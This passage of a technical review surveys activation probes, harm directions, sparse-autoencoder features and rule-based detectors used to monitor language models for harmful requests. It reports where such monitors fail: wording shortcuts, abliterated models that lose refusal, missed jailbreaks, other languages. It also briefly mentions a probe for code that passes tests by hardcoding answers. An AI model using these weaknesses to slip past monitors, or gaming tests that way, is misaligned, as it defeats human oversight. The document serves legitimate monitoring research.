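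Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, using 100 examples of each class. It averages the harmfulness score over all layers and flags a prompt if the result is positive. Across the three models, it caught 42–75% of successful persuasion jailbreaks, while the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 0–18%. But on Qwen2, Latent Guard caught only 54% of template jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3 caught 91%. Latent Guard also flagged up to 22% of the harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused, though Llama Guard 3 did worse on these. On Llorente-Saguer's plain requests, Llama Guard 3 clearly did better at a 1% false-positive rate. Neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere, because the two comparisons used very different prompts and Zhao and colleagues chose ones that the monitored models had handled wrongly.

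Zhao and colleagues also trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed.

### A harm direction in twelve models

Zhao and colleagues studied three chat models. In a 2026 single-author preprint, Llorente-Saguer tested whether a harm direction exists more widely, using twelve small models from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. Each family includes a base model (trained only to continue text), an instruction-tuned chat model and an abliterated version of the chat model.

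For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The best-performing method starts from the mean difference and adjusts $w$ to maximise a smooth version of the AUROC:

$$\hat{U}(w) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i,j} \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_i - x_j)\big)$$

The sum runs over all pairs of a harmful activation $x_i$ and a harmless one $x_j$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the sizes of the two classes. The logistic function $\sigma$ is near 1 when the harmful prompt scores much higher and near 0 when it scores much lower. The optimised direction was on average only 9° from the mean difference.

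With max-pooled activations from raw prompts, it reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 and a TPR of 0.797 at 1% FPR. Individual models ranged from 0.970 to 0.991 in AUROC and from 0.71 to 0.89 in TPR. The mean difference stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, while the optimised direction was still improving at 100. Llorente-Saguer also tested the mean difference on Qwen3.5 models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. It detected 72–91% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, with no sign of a decline as model size increased, but these models are all from one family and far smaller than frontier models.

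The base models, which have had no training in refusing requests, did about as well as the chat models. Abliteration did not remove the signal either. Llorente-Saguer writes in summary that the AUROC of abliterated models is within 0.003 of their chat versions, but the per-model results support this only for Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. The AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.974 in Qwen3.5 and from 0.988 to 0.981 in Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 detection rate also fell, from 0.834 to 0.718, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. These losses are too small to overturn the main conclusion that the detector does not need the model to be able to refuse.

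This result is less surprising given that abliteration removes one direction from the weights and the max-pooled harm direction is nearly perpendicular to it.

### More than one harm direction

As described earlier, max-pooling and last-token extraction give directions about 73° apart, even with the same prompts, template and layer. In individual models, the angle ranged from 63° to 78°. Llorente-Saguer computes the last-token direction the same way Arditi and colleagues compute their refusal direction, but chooses the layer by how well the direction separates prompts. The same vector can therefore be described as a harm direction or a refusal direction.

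The max-pooled direction had an average AUROC of 0.983 on last-token vectors, and the last-token direction had 0.940 on max-pooled ones.

The max-pooled direction can detect harm in last-token activations despite lying 73° from the last-token direction, because the activations vary less along it. If scores in each class are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.99 along the last-token direction means that the class means are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. The max-pooled direction captures only $\cos 73° = 0.29$ of that difference. With equal spread in every direction, the class means would be about 0.96 standard deviations apart along it, and the AUROC would be only 0.75. Its AUROC of 0.98 therefore implies that the standard deviation along it is about a third of that along the last-token direction. Unequal spread also makes the Fisher direction differ from the mean difference.

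The angle alone is therefore weak evidence for two separate harm features, and Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two directions are different views of one feature. Changing only the pooling method can produce an angle nearly as wide as the 84° that Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal, so their main evidence that these are separate signals is the steering experiment.

Llorente-Saguer also projected the last-token direction out of max-pooled vectors and fitted a new direction, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.02. A small change is roughly what the angle would predict, since removing a direction 73° away leaves $\sin 73° = 96\%$ of the mean difference.

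Removing a direction from the vectors used to fit it lowered the AUROC to an average of 0.60 for max-pooled raw prompts and 0.78 for last-token vectors with the template. (For Llama-3.2, two appendices give 0.81 and 0.60 for what appears to be the same last-token test.) Llorente-Saguer concludes that each extraction protocol concentrates the harm signal in one direction, but this result was almost certain even if several coordinates carried the signal. Removing the mean difference makes the two class means identical on the training prompts, so no linear score can separate those means. Suppose harm raises two coordinates equally, and either would be enough to detect it. The mean difference points along $(1, 1)$, and removing it leaves only $(1, -1)$, along which the classes have the same mean.

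Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. In Qwen2.5, Llorente-Saguer's projection-based detectors fell below an AUROC of 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, while an angle-based detector stayed above 0.95. This gap could be explained by large variation in activation length in those layers, since length affects projections but not angles.

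On current evidence, a model has many harm directions rather than a single one, and each depends on the extraction protocol and the examples used to fit it. A claim that an attack suppresses the harm direction, or that two models share one, is hard to interpret without these details.

### When training moves the direction

A developer might fit a direction once and reuse it after further training. Llorente-Saguer tested this by applying each base model's mean difference to the chat version. The last two columns give the TPR at 1% FPR on the chat model.

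| Family | Angle between base and chat directions | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.821 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.643 | 0.597 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.827 | 0.754 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.751 | 0.175 |

In three model families, the base model's direction remained usable in the chat model. In Gemma-3 it missed more than 80% of harmful prompts, although a newly fitted direction caught 75%. Harmful and harmless prompts were evidently still separable after chat training, but along a different direction. The reverse transfer also failed, with the chat model's direction catching only 18% of harmful prompts in the base model. That direction transferred much better to the abliterated version, where it caught 69%, compared with 71% for the version's own direction. Llorente-Saguer does not know why Gemma-3 differs from the other families.

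The AUROC of the transferred Gemma-3 direction was still 0.922, so a developer who checked only that number might have kept using the direction. The results for swapping pooling methods are also AUROCs and may hide similar losses at strict thresholds. Refitting takes only about 100 labelled prompts per class.

### The objection from wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for harmful requests mostly learn how the requests are worded. They trained support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap, on the last layer's activations at the last token. Accuracy exceeded 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

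They then trained the probe on Alpaca plus one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested it on datasets it had not seen. The table gives the range across seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Dolly is a collection of ordinary instructions and questions.

| Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
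|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 12–21% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 5–11% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

A badly placed threshold probably doesn't fully explain the low detection rates, though it could cause them even if the probe still ranked prompts well. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts in six of the seven models.

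Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84–100% accuracy on familiar datasets, usually above 95%. This shows that the usual tests are easy, but not that the probes use the same cues. They also had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in harmful prompts while keeping the structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes flagged 63–92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o then rephrased the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites to change their structure as well, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the safe questions in XSTest.

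The rewrites are good evidence that sentence form alone can trigger a probe. They are also slightly artificial, because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sounded like the original words, and some of the results are odd ("lauder clothes" for "launder money"). The training data also contained no harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones, so training did little to stop the probes from relying on form.

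Probes on the first layer were 94–98% accurate on familiar data, almost as good as probes on later layers, even though the model has done little processing by then. Using a small neural network instead of a linear classifier did not solve the problem. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models can therefore distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, so the weakness seems to come from how researchers train the probes.

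### Shortcuts from labels on whole conversations

A probe's training labels can lead it to learn shortcuts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Anthropic researchers, studies probes that monitor conversations on subjects including chemical and biological weapons. Such a probe scores every token as the conversation proceeds, but its training labels only mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. This is weak supervision, because the labels don't show which part of the text is harmful.

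A common method of training probes combines the token scores so that the highest ones dominate. A probe trained this way can correctly flag a harmful exchange by responding strongly to one technical term, but it will respond to the same term in a microbiology lesson. He et al. point out that an earlier system had these false alarms even though its training data included many harmless technical conversations, so they blame the training objective as well as the data.

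Their alternative averages the token scores $z_t$ over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest-scoring windows:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad z_{\text{exchange}} = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{t \in \text{top 8}} \bar{z}_t$$

The rule is meant to require evidence from several places. As written, though, the windows overlap, so one extreme token raises the score of all 16 windows that contain it. The top eight windows could therefore all come from the same spot, so the rule protects less against single keywords than it seems to. A second change penalises uneven scores within harmless exchanges, which discourages isolated spikes. Extending the penalty to harmful exchanges generally made the results worse, probably because harmful evidence can be scattered.

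He et al. report that the method raised the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 36% relative to strong earlier probes. The gains on chemistry were smaller. For chemistry, they used a version of AUROC that gives low false-positive rates more weight by putting the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale. This score rose from 78.9% to 81.7% on Llama 3.1, a gain about the size of the variation between runs, and by similar amounts on Qwen3 and Gemma 2. The improved probe still raises false alarms in long professional conversations full of technical terms.

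They also found that probes on the separate outputs of the attention or MLP steps did better than probes on the residual stream. For MLP outputs in chemistry, the improvement was 7–12 percentage points on the same measure. One possible reason is that the stream sums these outputs, which makes it harder for a linear probe to weight them separately.

Another of their experiments counts against the strongest version of the wording objection. They fine-tuned a model to read text in five ciphers, which scramble letters or replace them with numbers or other letters, and then tested a probe that had been trained only on the original model. Fine-tuning the model raised the probe's AUROC on enciphered text from about 60% to as much as 98.85%, compared with 99.9% on plain text. The enciphered prompts looked nothing like the probe's training text, so the probe must have responded to something the model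 had decoded. That could still be a dangerous topic or keyword rather than harmful intent.

### Testing the reply from held-out prompts

Llorente-Saguer's results offer a possible reply to Wang and colleagues. The directions were fitted only to AdvBench and Alpaca, but they also ranked HarmBench and JailbreakBench requests well, with an average AUROC of at least 0.96. They did not confuse the alarming-sounding questions in XSTest with harmful requests either. The average detection rates at 1% FPR show both how well the directions transferred and how much they lost:

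| Harmful prompts | Threshold set on Alpaca | Threshold set on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.867 | 0.941 |
| HarmBench | 0.596 | 0.769 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.650 | 0.807 |

With the Alpaca threshold, the detection rate drops from 87% on the familiar source to 60–65% on the others, a substantial loss but much smaller than the collapse Wang and colleagues found.

The form of the prompts may explain much of the gap between the two studies. AdvBench and Alpaca consist of instructions, so a direction fitted to them can't rely much on the difference between instructions and questions. The held-out harmful sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, are also mostly instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, so a probe trained to distinguish it from Alpaca may partly learn to associate questions with harm. Such a probe would miss harmful instructions and flag innocent questions. If this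 explanation is right, both sets of results are correct, and probes transfer well between datasets with a similar form.

The XSTest result is also weaker evidence that the directions detect harm than it looks. XSTest prompts are meant to be difficult, but the directions separated them from harmful requests more easily than they separated Alpaca prompts. A threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca prompts would typically flag an even smaller share of XSTest prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80% of them. A direction could do well on XSTest just by scoring questions lower than instructions. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, which rules out question marks as the cue but not phrases such as "how do I".

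The datasets may also differ in other ways. Even a random direction separated the harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.74 when its sign was chosen to give the higher value. Prompt length is one possible difference, because the maximum over many tokens tends to be larger than the maximum over a few. A word-counting classifier trained on the same 200 prompts would show how much of the performance could come from wording, but Llorente-Saguer's comparisons did not include one.

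The steering result from Zhao and colleagues is harder to explain by differences in wording, because steering along a direction that only tracked sentence form should not change a model's answer about whether a request could cause harm. The result shows that their direction contains something the model uses to judge harm, but it does not show that this component makes up most of a detector's score.

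A better test would compare harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and a form. JailbreakBench and XSTest both contain material for this, but Llorente-Saguer used only the harmful half of JailbreakBench and the safe half of XSTest. The results of *The Entanglement Wall* give reason to expect lower scores on matched prompts. Llorente-Saguer's detection rates also provide little evidence of how well the method would work on disguised requests, longer conversations or other languages.

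## Sparse features as detectors

In most tests so far, detectors built on the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have done no better than good probes on raw activations. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from ordinary text, without labels, and researchers call each entry a feature. A direction fitted to labelled prompts can mix harm with topic, sentence form and anything else that differs between the two classes. SAEs might separate these ingredients, and if one feature tracked only harm, a detector could monitor that feature alone.

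### Three features in two dimensions

The case for SAEs rests on superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A plane is enough to show why this works only if few features are active at once. Take three unit directions at 120° to each other:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

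The dot product of any two of the three feature directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation is $v_1$ and its projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct feature strengths. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features if only one is active at a time.

If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature looks half as strong as it is. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero. A strong feature can also hide a weak one. If the first has strength 1 and the second 0.4, their projections are 0.8 and −0.1, and the second feature seems absent.

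In a space with thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so any two features interfere far less. But there are also many more features, so a weakly active harm feature could still be hard to read.

### Encoder, code and decoder

An SAE tries to recover the list of active features from the activation. The encoder multiplies the activation $h$ by a learned matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero:

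$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wh + c)$$

The result $z$ is the sparse code. It has one entry per feature, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its entry in the code and adds the results to a constant vector, $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions. Training adjusts both parts to make this loss small:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

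The first term measures the reconstruction error, and $\Omega$, often the sum of the code's entries, penalizes codes that aren't sparse. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions above, with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $b = 0$, and the first two features are active at strength 1. The true code (1, 1, 0) reconstructs the activation perfectly but has a penalty of 0.4, so its loss is 0.4. The code (0.8, 0.8, 0) has an error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.32, for a lower loss of 0.36. The penalty makes features look weaker than they are. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries (TopK) or by setting entries below a learned threshold to zero (JumpReLU).

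The encoder may also miss the best code because it has only one step to find it. If its weights are just the three directions, it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), with a loss of 0.45. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the gap between the encoder's code and the best code as a separate problem from whether the dictionary is right.

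A low loss doesn't show that the dictionary is right either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Such results depend heavily on the settings. In another synthetic experiment, which Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 features when it kept 20 entries per input, but 23.4% when it kept 50.

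Features can also duplicate or absorb one another, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. In absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a "weapons" feature might not activate on a request about grenades because a separate grenade feature covers it. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent.

### Where the labels come from

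Features are only numbered after training, so another language model usually names them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the usual method in a 2025 report from Google DeepMind. The researchers give the labelling model passages in which the feature is active to different degrees, along with random passages in which it is inactive, and ask it to describe what activates the feature. To score the description, they give the model unmarked passages and ask it to estimate how active the feature is in each. The score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

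Labels can still be wrong or too broad. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" that picked out Italian subjects, with an AUROC of 0.989. Another feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, identified the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones, and was not active at all on the French for "living room". Someone monitoring a feature labelled "making explosives" could likewise miss requests in other languages.

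Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend treating a feature's label as a hypothesis and testing it on difficult negative examples. They also cite work in which SAEs trained on models with random weights got label scores similar to those for trained models in several settings. A good average label score is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned.

### Three ways to use the code

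The simplest detector monitors one SAE feature and raises an alarm when its activation exceeds a threshold at any token. This needs no training beyond the SAE itself, but someone has to choose the feature, either by trusting its label or by checking it against labelled examples.

The second approach trains a classifier on the sparse code. Researchers typically compute each feature's average value on harmful and on harmless prompts, keep the features with the largest differences (from 16 to about 1,000), and fit a logistic regression to those. The labels serve the same purpose as in an ordinary probe, but the classifier's inputs are sparse feature values instead of raw activations.

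The third approach counts the features that are active on a new input but were never active on a trusted collection of text. Unlike the other two, it produces an anomaly score. Researchers have tried it on quirky models, which are trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts.

Rare features make the count noisy. Suppose 20,000 features are each active in one document out of 10,000, independently of each other. After 10,000 trusted documents, about 37% of them will still never have been active. A new harmless document will then activate 0.74 unseen features on average, and about half of such documents will activate at least one. The alarm threshold therefore has to allow for the unseen features that harmless documents normally activate.

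### Sparse codes against raw activations

Most comparisons test the second approach. The best evidence for it comes from *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, by two OpenAI researchers (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). They trained an SAE with 512,000 features on GPT-4o, with about 64 active per token, and used it to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They max-pooled the feature activations over all tokens and kept the 1,000 most useful features. Classifiers built on these generally did better than probes on raw activations, and the researchers recommend the method when there is no compute to spare for further model runs.

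This result depended heavily on max-pooling. Max-pooling suits a sparse code because each entry is meant to stand for one concept, so the maximum shows whether that concept appeared anywhere in the text. Raw coordinates have no such meaning, and max-pooling them made Tillman and Mossing's probes worse. (It helped in Llorente-Saguer's tests on raw text, though less than adding the chat template did.) The SAE's advantage therefore came partly from using the whole text, while the best raw probe used only the last token.

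Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the raw probes a better way to pool. Their attention-pooled probe learns two directions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The direction $q$ determines each token's weight, and $v$ determines what the probe reads from that token. The table shows how often the SAE probe won on Gemma 2 9B.

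| SAE probe | Raw-activation probes | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

The pooled comparisons used at most 60 datasets, so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% amounts to seven datasets or fewer. Still, it shows that a weak baseline can explain much of an apparent SAE advantage.

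Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiment is larger, covering 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. It tests whether SAE probes help someone who already chooses the best of five standard methods using validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was chosen on 14 tasks, and adding it as an option slightly lowered average test performance. They then tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to do better: as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, and up to half the labels flipped at random. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain in any of them. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance because they were in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

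Smith and colleagues studied harmful intent directly, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on HarmBench and Alpaca prompts, adding four jailbreaks to harmful requests. They also included harmless tasks involving harmful-looking text, such as counting its words. The test set had prompts from other sources, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks. A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this set. The best single SAE feature didn't fit even the training data well. Classifiers using around 20 features did, but were clearly worse than the raw probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

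Because the baseline scored 0.999, SAEs could at best match it on this test. The score may have been so high partly because jailbreak wording made the harmful prompts easy to identify. But neither point explains why the sparse classifiers did worse on new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected them to do better there, hoping that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features would ignore accidental differences between the datasets. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

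Part of the gap comes from information that the SAE discards. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives a more extreme case, a published probe that detects when code passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's margin, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Removing the most relevant features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activation. A detector that uses only the SAE's features would miss most of the information this probe uses.

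### Why the results differ

The location of the evidence in the text probably matters a lot. Smith and colleagues found only a small benefit from max-pooling and suggest that the model already gathers information about harm at the token that ends the user's turn. The same seems true of sentiment, the one task where Tillman and Mossing's max-pooled SAE probes did worse than last-token probes when training data were scarce. Using the SAE at the last token alone removed most of that shortfall. SAEs thus look best when the evidence is spread through a text and the competing probe reads one position.

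This can't be the whole explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that studies on both sides of the dispute used pooling, and that they also differ in models, data and feature selection. Tillman and Mossing's SAE was also large and trained on chat data, while Kantamneni and colleagues used public SAEs. But the two studies' results are closer than their main conclusions suggest. When Tillman and Mossing tested transfer to other languages and to a different conversation format, the SAE probes also did worse than last-token raw probes in two of four cases.

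Tillman and Mossing also added a question to the end of the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the raw activations at the last token. This method needed the fewest training examples and transferred better than the SAE probes, but it requires an additional run of the model. Combining it with the SAE added little.

Ordinary probes need fewer harmful examples than one might expect, which weakens another argument for SAEs. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe, some on raw activations and some on SAE features, with one to ten positive examples. For the five best probes, adding many more negative examples raised the average AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonest answers, compared with balanced training. Negative examples are usually plentiful, so developers can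 often get this improvement with little extra effort.

Other recent comparisons are mostly negative for SAEs. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) finds that, at one layer of Gemma 2 27B, SAE features detect lies as well as raw activations or slightly worse. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows that SAE features used to classify malicious prompts are also vulnerable to shortcuts in the datasets. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), where the true features are known, supervised probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases caught.) The supervised probes had an advantage because their labels specified exactly which features to find.

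SAEs have been more useful for inspecting training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature responding to question marks was among the best at separating Alpaca from HarmBench, because only Alpaca contained questions. They then removed such differences from the data before training, which helped the raw probe as well. The questions in Alpaca may also partly explain Llorente-Saguer's good results on XSTest. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar flaws in data, but could also find them with ordinary probes.

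### GAVEL

An SAE finds features first and names them afterwards, so the concept that a safety team needs may not be among them. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, start from the names. They define 23 small elements of a conversation, such as making a threat, building trust, mentioning payment tools or telling the user to click something, and train a detector to recognise each one. Logical rules then combine the elements into nine kinds of misuse. The phishing rule, for example, is:

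*creating content* AND (*telling the user to click* OR *telling the user to provide something* OR *personal information*)

To train its detector, GAVEL collected 300 short texts for each element and asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element. It recorded the attention outputs in the model's middle and later layers, rather than the residual stream, and trained a small recurrent network on them. In use, the network gives each token a probability for every element. An element counts as present if its probability passes the element's threshold at any token in the conversation, and GAVEL raises an alarm if the elements present satisfy a rule. GAVEL doesn't need to learn a dictionary or reconstruct activations, but it can detect only elements that someone has already named.

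The rules also have a graded score. For elements that must all be present, it is the geometric mean of their probabilities. Three elements at 0.9 give a score of 0.9, but if one of them falls to 0.01, the score drops to 0.2. A rule can therefore avoid flagging harmless conversations that contain only some of its elements.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on Mistral 7B with dialogues generated by GPT-4.1, including 500 harmless ones on related subjects for each category of misuse. GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of at most 2% in every category. A classifier trained to recognise whole categories of misuse from the same kinds of activations had an AUROC of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 7%. Llama Guard 4 had an AUROC of 0.87. When harmless chatter diluted the harmful content, GAVEL still caught over 85% in every category, while GPT-4 acting as a judge fell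 to 12% in one category. GAVEL also worked in Spanish and Mandarin after training on English texts.

These numbers are probably somewhat optimistic. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test dialogues, so the two may share a style. On two public collections of ordinary dialogues, the false-positive rates were 0.8% and 8.8%. At the higher rate, if 1% of conversations were harmful and GAVEL caught 95% of them, about one alarm in ten would be correct. The paper's results are also inconsistent. Its main comparison shows no false positives for online-shopping scams or racism, but a separate test of the same type of activations shows false-positive rates of 14% and 9%.

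The rules could cause some of these errors. The shopping-scam rule requires personal information, a payment tool and an instruction to the user, and genuine customer support often involves all three. Elements count if they appear anywhere in the conversation, so they don't need to concern the same request. A user of the system can at least see which elements triggered the rule and rewrite it, which is much harder with a single harm direction. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave open how well GAVEL would resist an attacker who tries to cause harm without activating its elements.

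## Subspaces, axes and paths through the layers

Projecting an activation onto a single direction gives one number, while an SAE code can have half a million entries. Researchers also use a few directions together. All the vectors formed by scaling and adding those directions make up a subspace. Two directions give a plane, such as the one that contains the representations of the days of the week.

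### Inside and outside a subspace

To project onto a subspace, choose perpendicular unit vectors that span it and make them the columns of a matrix $U$. This splits an activation $x$ into a part inside the subspace and a remainder outside it:

$$Px = UU^\top x, \qquad (I - P)x = x - UU^\top x$$

Multiplying $x$ by $U^\top$ gives its coordinates within the subspace, and multiplying those coordinates by $U$ gives the part of $x$ inside the subspace as a vector in the full space. For example, if $x = (3, 4, 1)$ and the subspace is the plane of the first two axes, the coordinates are $(3, 4)$ and the part inside is $(3, 4, 0)$, with length 5. The remainder is $(0, 0, 1)$, with length 1.

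A classifier can take an activation's coordinates inside the subspace as its inputs. The length of the remainder, the part of the activation outside the subspace, can serve as an anomaly score if normal activations stay close to the subspace. A detector that uses only the first two coordinates would miss any concept that lies along the third axis.

The formula requires perpendicular columns. Projecting out two directions that aren't perpendicular, one after the other, doesn't fully remove the plane they span. Starting from $(0, 1)$, removing $(1, 0)$ changes nothing, and then removing $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The two directions span the whole plane, so a correct projection would leave $(0, 0)$.

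### Choosing the subspace

The most common method, principal component analysis (PCA), needs no labels. It subtracts the mean activation and finds the direction along which activations vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most remaining variance that is perpendicular to all earlier ones. The first few directions become the columns of $U$.

Activations vary for many reasons, including topic and length, so the largest principal components may be unrelated to the concept. Suppose one coordinate tracks prompt length, with a variance of 100 and the same average for harmful and harmless prompts. A second has a variance of only 0.25 within each class, but the class means are 2 apart. PCA ranks the length coordinate first, even though it can't separate the classes. Keeping only the first component therefore discards the second coordinate, which separates them by four standard deviations.

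In the twelve models Llorente-Saguer studied, the harm direction was on average 82° from the top component of harmless activations. That angle isn't surprising, since random directions would be even closer to perpendicular. The detection results are clearer, because scoring prompts along the top component gave an AUROC of 0.665, within the range that random directions reached on the same prompts.

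Another way to get a subspace is to train several probes and combine their directions. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained one probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hatred, on the attention outputs of Llama 3.1 8B. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the squared length of the probe vectors. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of that squared length.

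This is weaker evidence for a single harm dimension than it seems. All the probes used Alpaca prompts as their harmless class, so anything that distinguishes Alpaca from the harmful dataset could appear in all 55 directions. The probes' average accuracy also fell from 90% on familiar data to 65% on HarmBench requests and school maths problems, where guessing would give 50%.

Shah and colleagues also projected out each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe still worked well. Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test but removed the mean difference, and refitting mostly failed, as expected. A probe's direction generally differs from the mean difference, so removing the probe's direction leaves some of the gap between the classes. In the earlier two-coordinate example, removing the Fisher direction leaves the class means 0.94 standard deviations apart. Neither test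 measures how many dimensions harm occupies.

A third method fits a regression to labels for several quantities at once. It finds the matrix $W$ and constant $c$ for which $Wx + c$ best predicts the labels, and the rows of $W$ span the subspace.

### Beliefs in a plane

A regression of this kind provided an early and unusually clear example of structure in a subspace. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from artificial sources whose workings they knew exactly.

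One example source endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, it is either the fixed 1, and a random digit comes next, or the random digit, and a 0 comes next. The first explanation is twice as likely, so the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. If another 1 follows, that second 1 must be the random digit, so the next digit is certainly 0.

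Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the point moves as tokens arrive. For the source in the main experiment, the possible points form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at ever smaller scales. Although the transformer received only the tokens, a regression found a plane in its 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations closely reproduced the fractal.

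A regression can force data into a desired shape, so Shai and colleagues tested whether theirs had. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the projected points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The original pattern held on new inputs when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the data.

Another source had 36 possible beliefs, several of which predicted the same next token. The final layer did not represent these beliefs faithfully, but the concatenated activations of all layers did. The model can merge beliefs that lead to the same prediction before it produces its output, so a detector that reads only the last layer could miss distinctions present in earlier layers. But these were tiny models with known hidden states, and nobody has an equally exact description of harm to fit a regression to.

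### How many dimensions refusal needs

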